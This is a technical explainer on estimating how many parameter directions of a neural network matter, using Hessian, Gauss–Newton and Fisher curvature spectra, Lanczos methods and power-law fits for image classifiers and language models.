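# Measuring the effective dimension of neural networks with power-law curvature spectra

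## What does it mean for a network to use fewer parameters than it has?

The effective dimension of a neural network is an estimate of how many independent adjustments of its parameters meaningfully change what it computes. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Small image classifiers have hundreds of thousands of parameters, and large language models have billions. Moving the parameters a fair distance in most directions barely changes the outputs. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate how many directions do matter, and the results often differ widely, largely because there is no sharp cutoff between the directions that matter and the ones that don't.

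The smallest example has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) equal to $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ by 5 and lowering $v$ by 5 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss depends only on the sum and is lowest everywhere on the line $u+v=0$, so the model effectively uses one parameter. Either parameter could minimize the loss alone, so neither can be singled out as redundant. The redundant quantity is their difference, $u-v$, which has no effect on the loss.

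Real networks contain the same cancellation in a less obvious form. If a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) show in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that, for two layers of weights, any invertible matrix inserted between the layers cancels against its inverse. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, such a network has 460 parameters and 400 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The remaining 60 match the entries of the single 3-by-20 matrix equivalent to the two layers. If a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, is added between the layers, only 20 directions still have exactly no effect, one rescaling per hidden unit. The other 380 now affect the output, usually only slightly, so it is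 no longer obvious how many parameters the network uses.

A network's parameter count does not measure how many parameters it uses. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) point out in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* that $n$ data points can determine at most $n$ parameters of a linear model with one output, however many it has. The count can also be a misleading guide to generalization, because once an image classifier is wide enough to fit its training data, making it wider still often lowers its error on new images. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that generalization depends on which functions the parameters favor, and that a flexible model with a strong preference for simple functions need not overfit.

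People have hoped that a better count of the parameters a network uses might predict generalization, meaning how well the network does on new data compared with its training data. They have also hoped it might explain simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions when complicated ones fit the data equally well. A third hope is that a change in the count during training might signal the formation of a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

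### The loss around a trained network

Most definitions of effective dimension start from how the loss bends. Write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters, $f(x,\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the error on one example. The loss is the average over $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

For regression $\ell$ is usually the squared error. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. After a small step $\delta$ away from $\theta$,

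$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss, which is zero at a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For $(u+v)^2$ every entry of the Hessian is 2.

An eigenvector of such a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying the all-2s matrix by $(1,1)$ gives $(4,4)$, so that direction is steep, with eigenvalue 4, while multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives zero, so that direction is flat. In general, a step away from a minimum raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sum_k h_k c_k^2$, where $c_k$ is the length of the step along the $k$-th eigenvector and $h_k$ is its eigenvalue. The sum has no cross terms, so each direction contributes separately and it makes sense to count them. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and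 variability can coexist*, compare the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters in place.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how well a quadratic approximates the loss of a language model with 150 million parameters. They saved the model at every tenth of training, replaced the true loss with a quadratic one built at that point, and continued training. From the 10% mark, the approximation failed almost at once. From the 90% mark, it predicted the fall in the loss to within a tenth for another 8 to 10% of the training budget; the longest stretch they tried was 10%. This is decent support for using curvature to describe a network late in training. It is weaker evidence for the very flat directions, where the quadratic term is close to zero and higher-order terms can take over. For example, the loss $w^4$ has no curvature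 at its minimum, yet changing $w$ still changes the loss. The learning coefficient, a measure based on volume, is meant for such cases.

### Hessian, Gauss–Newton and Fisher

Papers on effective dimension compute eigenvalues from at least three different matrices, and often treat them as interchangeable. Sometimes they are. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_m r_{im}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_m(x_i,\theta)}_{R}.$$

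The matrix $J_i$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $A_i$ holds the second derivatives of the error with respect to the outputs. The number $r_{im}$ is the slope of the error with respect to output $m$. For squared error with the usual factor of ½, it is the prediction minus the target. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the Hessian we would get if the network were linear in its parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues as long as the error is convex in the outputs, as it is for both common losses. The residual term $R$ holds the curvature of the network function, multiplied by the remaining errors.

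For concreteness, take the network that computes $ab$, with a single training example, target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12(ab-y)^2$. At $a=b=1$,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=(1-y)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the target is 1, the fit is exact, $R$ vanishes, and both matrices have eigenvalues 2 and 0. This is $(u+v)^2$ again, up to scale. If the target is 0.5, the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues are still 2 and 0, but the Hessian's are 2.5 and −0.5, so the idle direction now appears to lead downhill. This happens because the settings with the same output lie on the curve $ab=1$, while the Hessian measures curvature along a straight line that leaves it. Kühn and Rosenow state that, in general, a continuous change of parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged is always a zero direction of $G$, but is guaranteed to be a zero direction of $H$ only where the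 gradient vanishes.

In this example, $R$ changes only the entries that link $a$ to $b$, not the diagonal entries. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives the same pattern for two ReLU layers, in which the Hessian and Gauss–Newton matrix agree within each layer but differ across layers. Martens (2014) makes a common mistake in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, a widely used reference on these matrices, by saying that the full matrices coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists.

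Many authors drop $R$ because it is zero when the network fits every example exactly, but dropping it can hide real effects. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, trained image classifiers with ReLU and with GELU, a similar but smooth function, and got the same accuracy from both. When they added a penalty on the size of the gradient, accuracy rose for GELU and fell for ReLU over a similar range of penalty strengths, and they traced the difference to $R$.

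The Fisher matrix $F$ comes from a different question. Instead of asking how much the loss changes, it asks how much the predictions change. Treat the output as a probability distribution $p_\theta$ over labels, and measure the difference between old and new predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Averaged over the training inputs,

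$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta .$$

Computing the Fisher information matrix $F$ doesn't require the true labels. One way to compute it is to draw labels from the network's own predictions, take the gradient of their log-probability, and average the outer product of that gradient with itself.

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix $F$ equals the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, provided the softmax, which turns raw outputs into probabilities, counts as part of the loss, not the network. This is because $A_i$ does not depend on the label for these losses, so it makes no difference whether the label came from the data or from the model (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*). The equality holds throughout training, and both matrices equal $H$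 when no errors remain.

Under cross-entropy, however, a low training loss makes $R$ small but does not by itself make it small compared with $G$. Suppose a yes/no classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct answer on some example. That example enters $G$ with weight $p(1-p)$ and $R$ with weight $1-p$. As $p$ approaches 1, both weights vanish at about the same rate.

A fourth matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses the observed labels in place of labels drawn from the model. Despite its name, it is not in general an estimate of the Fisher matrix. In the yes/no classifier its weight is $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.99$ that is 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller than the true Fisher matrix's weight of 0.0099. The two would match if the classifier were wrong on one such example in a hundred, as its confidence implies, but a network that has fitted its whole training set is wrong on none of them. Kunstner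 and colleagues point out more generally that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one only when the model is correct and there is plenty of data relative to the model's size, and that it goes to zero when the data are perfectly fitted, even where the Hessian does not.

The naming adds to the confusion because some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine learning papers call the Fisher. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) still warns readers that the empirical Fisher and the Fisher differ. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that the empirical version remains popular for scoring the importance of individual parameters, despite the criticism. Readers of a "Fisher-based" dimension should check where the labels came from.

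The eigenvalues of all these matrices also depend on how the network is parametrized. Setting $a=2$ and $b=\tfrac12$ in the example above leaves the function unchanged but raises the top Gauss–Newton eigenvalue from 2 to 4.25. Maddox and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing only networks with the same parametrization.

### Spectra with a gap and without one

The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, $h_1, h_2, \dots$. Counting the large eigenvalues would be easy if the spectrum had a clear gap. For example, if a network had a million parameters, with 50 eigenvalues near 1 and the rest below one millionth, any cutoff between those levels would give a count of 50.

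In 2020, Maddox and colleagues described trained networks in roughly these terms, with a few large eigenvalues and the rest near zero. Kühn and Rosenow produced something like this on purpose by training a network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after rescaling the images so that 100 directions of variation had equal strength and the others very little. Apart from a few outliers, the top 900 eigenvectors lay almost entirely outside the directions that would be idle in a linear network, and the remaining eigenvectors lay almost entirely inside them. When the images kept their natural variation, the transition between the two groups was gradual.

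A power-law spectrum has no gap anywhere. Its eigenvalues follow

$$h_k=h_1\,k^{-s},$$

where $s$ is the decay exponent. With $s=1$ the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first and the thousandth is a thousandth of it. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, the spectrum is a straight line with slope $-s$.

Some papers instead report the density of eigenvalues, or how many fall near each value $h$. Solving for the rank gives $(h_1/h)^{1/s}$ eigenvalues above $h$, and differentiating gives a density proportional to $h^{-(1+1/s)}$. This density exponent is easy to confuse with $s$. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, fitted the leading eigenvalues of small image classifiers and found $s$ close to 1, which is a density exponent close to 2. Bauer and colleagues report a density of about $1/h$ for the small eigenvalues of a twenty-layer classifier.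 That density corresponds to the limit of very large $s$, not to $s=1$. In this limit, each eigenvalue is a constant fraction of the one before, so the decay is exponential in rank. A spectrum can therefore lack a gap without being a power law in rank.

A power-law spectrum has no gap between large and small curvatures, so the number of directions that count as determined by the data depends on a chosen resolution $z$, the smallest curvature that qualifies. If the $i$th largest curvature is $h_i = h_1 i^{-s}$, with $s=1$ and $h_1=1$, a resolution of 0.01 gives 100 directions and a resolution of 0.0001 gives 10,000 for the same network. The physicist David MacKay's effective number of parameters replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, but it still requires a choice of $z$.

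The count also depends on the choice of matrix. Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix agree in their language model, but the exponent fitted to the small eigenvalues was about 0.96 for Gauss–Newton and 0.65 for the Hessian. In that range, making the resolution ten times finer multiplies the Gauss–Newton count by about 11 and the Hessian count by about 35.

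## How can the spectrum of a matrix too large to store be measured?

Even one layer's Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, is too large to store. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (Ilin, 2025) gives the example of a 768-by-768 weight matrix in a small language model. The weight matrix has 589,824 parameters, so its Hessian has about 350 billion entries. The Hessian of a whole model with 150 million parameters has more than 20 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore work out the spectrum from the Hessian's products with well-chosen vectors, which they can compute without building the matrix.

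### Multiplying by a matrix without building it

Take a vector $q$ with one entry per parameter. The Hessian-vector product $Hq$ is the rate at which the gradient $g$ changes as the parameters move along $q$, and it is itself a gradient:

$$Hq=\nabla_\theta\,(g^\top q).$$

A first backward pass computes $g$, and a second differentiates the dot product of $g$ and $q$, which gives the Hessian's product with $q$. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, the gradient is $(2(u+v),\,2(u+v))$. With $q=(1,0)$, the dot product is $2(u+v)$, whose gradient is $(2,2)$, the first column of the Hessian. Multiplying $q$ by $J_i$, then $A_i$, then $J_i^\top$, and averaging over the examples gives its product with the Gauss–Newton matrix.

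The two-pass method is exact up to rounding, but the software must keep a record of the first pass in memory. Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that the usual tools for splitting a large model across GPUs discard that record. His software instead places whole layers on different GPUs, which preserves the record but leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the second pass by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

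$$Hq\approx\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon q)-g(\theta-\varepsilon q)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

This finite-difference method takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients and works with the usual tools. On a model with 32 billion parameters, it was about four times as fast as HessFormer. Its accuracy depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. If the step is too large, the curvature changes along the way. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. When Granziol and Juarev tried several steps on a 160-million-parameter model, both 0.00001 and 0.01 gave a spectrum like that of a random matrix. Distinct large eigenvalues appeared only for steps between about 0.0001 and 0.001.

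### The Lanczos recurrence

The Lanczos algorithm, which dates from 1950, turns a series of these products into a small matrix with similar eigenvalues. Start with a random vector $q_1$ of length 1 and compute $Hq_1$. Let $a_1$ be the component of the result along $q_1$. Subtract that component, let $b_1$ be the length of the remainder, and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get $q_2$. Then multiply $q_2$ by $H$ and continue, each time subtracting the components along the current vector and the one before it. Each step satisfies

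$$Hq_j=b_{j-1}q_{j-1}+a_jq_j+b_jq_{j+1}.$$

In exact arithmetic there is no need to subtract anything along the older vectors. Because $H$ is symmetric, the component of $Hq_j$ along an older $q_i$ equals the component of $Hq_i$ along $q_j$, and $Hq_i$ involves no vector later than $q_{i+1}$. After $m$ steps the coefficients form a tridiagonal matrix, with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal and right beside it:

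$$T_m=\begin{pmatrix}a_1&b_1&&\\b_1&a_2&\ddots&\\&\ddots&\ddots&b_{m-1}\\&&b_{m-1}&a_m\end{pmatrix}.$$

Standard software can easily find the eigenvalues of $T_m$ for $m$ in the thousands. These eigenvalues, called Ritz values, estimate the eigenvalues of $H$.

The algorithm can be worked by hand on the Hessian of $(u+v)^2$, whose entries are all 2. Multiplying the starting vector $q_1=(1,0)$ by this matrix gives $(2,2)$, so $a_1=2$, the remainder is $(0,2)$, and $b_1=2$. If we stop here, the only Ritz value is 2, the average of the true eigenvalues 4 and 0. A second step gives $a_2=2$, and the eigenvalues of $T_2$ are exactly 4 and 0. For a real network, the run stops long before finding every eigenvalue, so most Ritz values represent a group of eigenvalues.

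### From Ritz values to a spectrum

To draw a spectrum, we also need to know what fraction of the eigenvalues each Ritz value represents. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature gets this fraction, the weight $w_i$, by squaring the first entry of the Ritz value's unit-length eigenvector of $T_m$. The weights add up to 1. In the example above, both weights are ½ because each Ritz value represents one of the two eigenvalues.

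This works because the weight measures how much of the starting vector lies along the eigenvectors in the group. In a model with $N$ parameters, a random starting vector has on average $1/N$ of its squared length along each eigenvector, so a weight of $w_i$ represents about $Nw_i$ eigenvalues. Plotting the weights against the Ritz values gives a spectral density, and summing $Nw_i$ from the largest Ritz value down gives each Ritz value an approximate rank.

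One random starting vector is usually enough. An appendix to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a bound implying that, for a group of $K$ eigenvalues, the typical relative error from the random start is at most $\sqrt{2/K}$. This limit is 45% for a group of ten and 0.14% for a group of a million. Meterez and colleagues also found that one vector sufficed, and that computing time was better used on more steps than on more vectors.

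Stopping after $m$ steps causes a separate error, because the weights give the size of each group of eigenvalues but not the spread within it. Gauss–Radau quadrature bounds this error. Adding one row and one column to $T_m$, with the new corner entry chosen to make $x$ an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix, gives bounds on the number of eigenvalues above $x$. The total weight above $x$ gives the lower bound, and including the weight at $x$ gives the upper bound. Repeating this for many values of $x$ produces an error band around the spectrum. The band does not cover rounding errors or the randomness of the starting vector.

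### Ghost eigenvalues and the cost of removing them

Because of rounding errors, the older vectors cannot be ignored. Once a Ritz value has converged to a true eigenvalue, later vectors should have no component along the corresponding eigenvector. Rounding leaves a tiny component, which grows over the following steps until the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again. The vectors are then no longer orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and the computed spectrum contains duplicate, or "ghost", eigenvalues. Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and recommends stopping before step 20.

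The standard remedy is reorthogonalization: storing every vector and subtracting from each new one its components along all the earlier ones. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps, so they reorthogonalized in their 1,200-step runs on a 150-million-parameter model. The stored vectors took up about 750 GB, spread across 16 H100 GPUs. Each product used 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so one run processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as the model saw in training. They found no significant difference in the spectrum when they used 100 million tokens per product instead.

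Ghosts may matter less for the small eigenvalues. In a 4,600-step run on a similar model, Halder and colleagues found 2,261 pairs of duplicates, all above a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, so about half of the steps went into finding eigenvalues again. This makes sense because an eigenvalue must converge before it can produce a ghost, and the small, closely spaced eigenvalues converge extremely slowly.

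### How far down the spectrum can a run reach?

A run of $m$ steps resolves eigenvalues down to about

$$h_{\min}\approx\frac{h_1}{m^2}.$$

The reason is that every vector the run produces is a combination of $q_1, Hq_1, H^2q_1$ and so on, so the run can separate eigenvalues only as well as a polynomial of limited degree can. To isolate the eigenvalues below some value $x$, we need a polynomial that equals 1 at zero and stays close to zero from $x$ to $h_1$. Halder and colleagues show that the best polynomial of degree $m$ stays below $2e^{-2m\sqrt{x/h_1}}$ on that range. At $x=h_1/m^2$ this bound is 0.27, which is poor separation. At $x=10h_1/m^2$ it is 0.004. The limit is therefore gradual, and $h_1/m^2$ gives only its rough location.

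With 1,200 steps, the smallest resolvable eigenvalue is about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. Doubling the number of steps makes the smallest resolvable eigenvalue four times smaller. The Hessian's spectrum is harder to measure than the Gauss–Newton matrix's because the Hessian also has large negative eigenvalues, and the algorithm must resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the values near zero. Meterez and colleagues estimate that this halves the effective number of steps, so the smallest resolvable eigenvalue is four times larger.

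Reaching 1.5 million times below the top sounds thorough, but it can still miss most of the spectrum. Suppose the eigenvalues follow a power law with the exponent of 0.96 that Meterez and colleagues fitted to the Gauss–Newton tail. The rank at which the eigenvalue has fallen by a factor of 1.5 million is then

$$k\approx(1.5\times10^6)^{1/0.96}\approx 3\times10^6.$$

That is about 2% of 150 million directions. Halder and colleagues conclude that roughly 98% of the directions lie below the limit.

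The 98% is an extrapolation that assumes the tail's exponent holds up to the largest eigenvalue. Halder and colleagues also ran 9,400 steps on a similar model, using the Gauss–Newton matrix rescaled by the optimizer Adam. Their counts from that run imply that roughly 70% of directions lie below the 1,200-step limit. By either estimate, most directions are unresolved. The run gives a rough count of the eigenvalues below the limit, but doesn't establish whether they continue the power law, level off or drop to zero.

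More steps would help only up to a point, because the products contain rounding errors. Even with 64-bit numbers, Halder and colleagues could not trust their estimates of the tail's shape for eigenvalues below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest. Estimating the learning coefficient avoids this problem because it involves sampling nearby parameters instead of computing a spectrum.

### Ten steps on a 120-billion-parameter model

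Storing 1,200 vectors for a model with 120 billion parameters would take more than 500 terabytes. Granziol and Juarev computed spectral densities for open language models up to that size, but for the largest they took only 10 steps and did not reorthogonalize. By the $h_1/m^2$ rule, 10 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest.

Granziol's earlier results for a model with 70 billion parameters show how little of the tail 10 steps reveal. On Wikipedia text, the 10 Ritz values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000. One of them, at 0.0145, had a weight of 1.0000 to four decimal places. The other nine together represented about 50 of the 70 billion directions. On news text, the Ritz value with nearly all the weight was about 0.000001. Both values are far below what 10 steps can resolve, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of how flat the typical direction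 is.

Such a run can give the rough size of the most extreme eigenvalues and reveal large negative ones, which appeared in both the 70-billion and the 120-billion-parameter models. It can also show that only a tiny fraction of directions have curvature anywhere near the maximum. It cannot measure a decay exponent or show that the spectrum has a gap. With only 10 points, a smooth power law would also produce an empty stretch like the one between 0.0145 and the next Ritz value, 4,249. Granziol notes that he cannot tell from his data whether the Hessian has many exactly flat directions or many nearly flat ones.

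### Approximating the matrix instead

Another way to estimate the small eigenvalues is to replace the matrix with a simpler one. A block-diagonal approximation keeps the curvature within each layer and sets the curvature between layers to zero.

Granziol and Juarev tested whether the Hessian is block-diagonal by layer in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the calculation for each layer with the vector's entries outside that layer set to zero. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would agree within the layer. Instead, the average error was 94% of the size of the true result, and the cosine similarity was 0.31, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

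On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the error was 121% and the cosine similarity was close to zero. This second result is less convincing because two unrelated vectors would give similar numbers. Noise in the finite differences may therefore be partly responsible.

Ilin, however, computed exact pieces of a Hessian covering up to 1,800 parameters and judged them to be approximately diagonal. Both findings can be right. Each entry linking two different parameters may be tiny, but a full Hessian has so many of them that their combined effect is large.

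Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, simplifies the Fisher matrix further. It usually starts from the block-diagonal approximation and then compresses each block. For a layer with input $a$, let $d$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. In the simplest case, where the layer acts once per example, K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

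$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes dd^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[dd^\top\big].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a 768-by-768 layer, the approximation replaces a matrix of about 350 billion entries with two matrices of about 590,000 entries each. Each of its eigenvalues is an eigenvalue of the first matrix times an eigenvalue of the second, so computing the whole spectrum, including the smallest values, takes little computation.

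K-FAC discards any relationship between the size of a layer's inputs and the size of the gradients at its outputs. Suppose a layer has one weight, with input $a$ and output gradient $d$, and there are two equally likely cases, one with $a=1$ and $d=0$, the other with $a=0$ and $d=1$. The true curvature is the average of $a^2d^2$, which is zero. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $d^2$, which gives ½ × ½ = ¼, so a flat direction appears curved. Errors like this can distort an effective dimension computed from K-FAC.

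The block-diagonal form of K-FAC also omits the curvature between layers. Granziol and Juarev's test suggests that this omitted curvature could be large, but they tested the Hessian, while K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix. Some of the curvature they found between layers may come from the residual term $R$, which the Fisher matrix does not contain.

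## What do measured spectra look like, and are they power laws?

Researchers have described the curvature spectrum of a trained network in three main ways: as a bulk of eigenvalues near zero with a few large outliers, as a power law, or as a "sloppy" spectrum in which each eigenvalue is a roughly constant fraction of the one before. These shapes imply very different numbers of directions with curvature above a given value.

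### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Levent Sagun and colleagues made early measurements of Hessian eigenvalues in 2016 and 2018, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on artificial data made of Gaussian clusters. Most eigenvalues formed a bulk close to zero, and the number of large outliers roughly matched the number of classes. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews this work and later studies. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues saw the same pattern across many architectures, and Vardan Papyan saw it in the Gauss–Newton matrix. Bauer and colleagues also found it in their twenty-layer image classifier, which has ten classes and about ten large eigenvalues.

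There is a simple reason to expect about one outlier per class. The Gauss–Newton matrix is an average of outer products of gradients. To simplify, give each example $i$ a single gradient vector $d_i$. Let $m_c$ be the average gradient in class $c$, and $\pi_c$ the fraction of examples in that class. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i d_i d_i^\top=\sum_c \pi_c\, m_c m_c^\top+S,$$

where $S$ measures how far the gradients spread around their class averages. With ten classes, the sum over classes has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues. If examples from the same class have similar gradients, that sum is large, $S$ is small, and ten eigenvalues stand out from the rest.

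The bulk is harder to explain. Sagun's group attributed part of it to a shortage of data. If a network has one output and 10,000 parameters, 1,000 examples leave at least 9,000 of the Gauss–Newton matrix's 10,000 directions exactly flat. Arjevani points out that this cannot be the whole reason, because the bulk remains when examples far outnumber parameters.

A power law also looks like a bulk with outliers on an ordinary histogram. If 100,000 eigenvalues follow $h_k=1/k$, only ten of them are 0.1 or larger, while 99,900 are below 0.01. A histogram running from 0 to 1 would show one tall bar at the left and a few isolated short bars to the right. Yet this spectrum has no gap after the tenth eigenvalue, since the eleventh is 91% as large. To tell a gap from a smooth decline, we need to plot each eigenvalue against its rank, with both axes logarithmic.

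### Power-law fits to small image classifiers

Xie and colleagues made such plots for LeNet, an early convolutional network with tens of thousands of parameters. After training, the 6,000 largest eigenvalues lay close to a straight line, except that about ten of the very largest deviated slightly.

They estimated the exponent from the $K$ largest eigenvalues, usually with $K=1{,}000$. In terms of the decay exponent $s$, their formula is

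$$\hat s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{h_k}{h_K}.$$

The estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio of each eigenvalue to the last one in the window. For an exact power law, each logarithm equals $s\ln(K/k)$. The average of $\ln(K/k)$ over the window is close to 1, so the estimate is approximately $s$.

To judge the fit, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. At every curvature, compare the fraction of eigenvalues below it with the fraction that the fitted power law implies; the distance is the largest difference between the two. For 1,000 eigenvalues, a distance above 0.043 rejects the power law at the 5% significance level. (The text of the paper gives this rule backwards, but the tables apply it correctly.) The results for LeNet trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent were:

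| Images | Distance before training | Distance after training | Exponent $s$ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.097 | 0.013 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.066 | 0.028 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 0.094 | 0.032 | 1.10 |

The test rejected a power law for every untrained network and for none of the trained ones. Other optimizers gave somewhat steeper spectra, with exponents up to 1.20 on MNIST and 1.36 on CIFAR-10.

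There is much less evidence for ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, because Xie and colleagues tested only its top 50 eigenvalues. The exponents ranged from 0.77 to 1.26 depending on the optimizer and the dataset, with a typical standard error of about 0.12. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top 50 eigenvalues may all be class outliers.

Even for LeNet, the test is weaker than it looks. With $s=1$, half of the 1,000 eigenvalues are within a factor of two of the smallest one in the window, and 90% are within a factor of ten. The distance depends on fractions of eigenvalues, so it mostly reflects the smaller eigenvalues. Moving the ten largest eigenvalues upward by any amount changes the measured fractions by at most 0.01, so the test could miss a clear gap below the class outliers.

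The threshold is also too lenient. It assumes independent samples and a curve chosen in advance, but the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, and Xie and colleagues fitted the exponent to the same eigenvalues they then tested. The MNIST result would easily pass a stricter threshold, but the CIFAR-100 result passes the current one by a smaller margin.

More importantly, they did not fit any alternatives to the power law. A distance below the threshold means the data are compatible with a power law, but the data may be just as compatible with a log-normal distribution or with a power law that holds over only part of the range. To choose between these, we would have to fit each one to the same eigenvalues and compare the fits.

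Some trained networks failed even this test, so the straight line depends on the network, the data and the training. A two-layer network with 30 hidden units failed, while one with 50 passed. LeNet failed when trained on only 600 images, and also when 40% of its labels were wrong. A four-layer network without any nonlinearity failed, but adding ReLUs reduced its distance from 0.122 to 0.013.

Batch size, the number of examples in each update, had an abrupt effect. On MNIST, the distance rose from 0.013 with batches of 640 to 0.278 with batches of 768, then fell to 0.129 with batches of 1,024. The paper gives only one value per setting. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. In the paper's standard 50 passes through the data, batches of 128 allow about 23,000 updates and batches of 60,000 allow only 50. After 50 updates, a network may resemble an untrained one simply because it has barely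 trained.

### A head and a tail in a language model

Qian-Yuan Tang and colleagues extended the power-law fits to language models in 2025. Meterez and colleagues then measured a much longer stretch of the spectrum, out to ranks in the millions, in their 150-million-parameter model. They trained it with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences, and measured the spectrum at 10%, 50% and 100% of training.

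At each point they examined the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, with and without preconditioning. The optimizer Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so parameters with large gradients take smaller steps. This is equivalent to measuring each parameter in its own units, which changes the curvature, and the preconditioned matrix is the curvature in those units.

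With batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into two parts near rank 8,192, the size of the model's vocabulary. The eigenvectors before the split (the "head") lay mostly in the unembedding, the last layer, which scores every possible next token. Those after the split (the "tail") were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count.

This resembles the older pattern of one outlier per class. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, so this one has 8,192 classes. If the head's length is proportional to vocabulary size, a model with GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary should have a head about six times as long. But Meterez and colleagues used only one vocabulary size, so the match is a single data point.

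The split disappeared with batches of 1,024. The proposed explanation is that the unembedding's curvature lines up with individual parameters, so Adam can cancel it by rescaling each parameter separately. Adam cancels it completely when batches are large, but when they are small, noise dominates the gradient sizes that Adam tracks, so Adam removes only the square root of the curvature.

The tail was much more stable. Its fitted exponents, 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian, did not depend on the batch size or preconditioning. When Meterez and colleagues rescaled the spectra to agree at rank one million, the Gauss–Newton tails coincided from about rank 100,000 to 10 million. The spectra also changed little between the middle and end of training. Batch size may therefore affect the top of the spectrum much more than the tail, which would fit with its strong effect on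 the top 1,000 eigenvalues in LeNet.

Two networks with the same exponent $s$ can still have different effective dimensions. Doubling every eigenvalue doesn't change the exponent, but when $s$ is close to 1, it roughly doubles the number of directions with eigenvalues above a fixed resolution $z$. The exponent only determines how this number grows as $z$ shrinks.

The curvatures in the tail add up to a large total. If $s$ were exactly 1, ranks 10,000 to 100,000 would have the same total curvature as ranks 1,000 to 10,000, because there are ten times as many directions and each has about a tenth of the curvature. Each tenfold range has about 10% more total curvature than the one before at $s=0.96$, and more than twice as much at $s=0.65$.

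Meterez and colleagues also asked how much the model could still improve along each direction. If $g_k$ is the gradient's component along the $k$-th eigenvector, then moving to the bottom of the quadratic along that direction lowers the loss by

$$\frac{g_k^2}{2h_k}.$$

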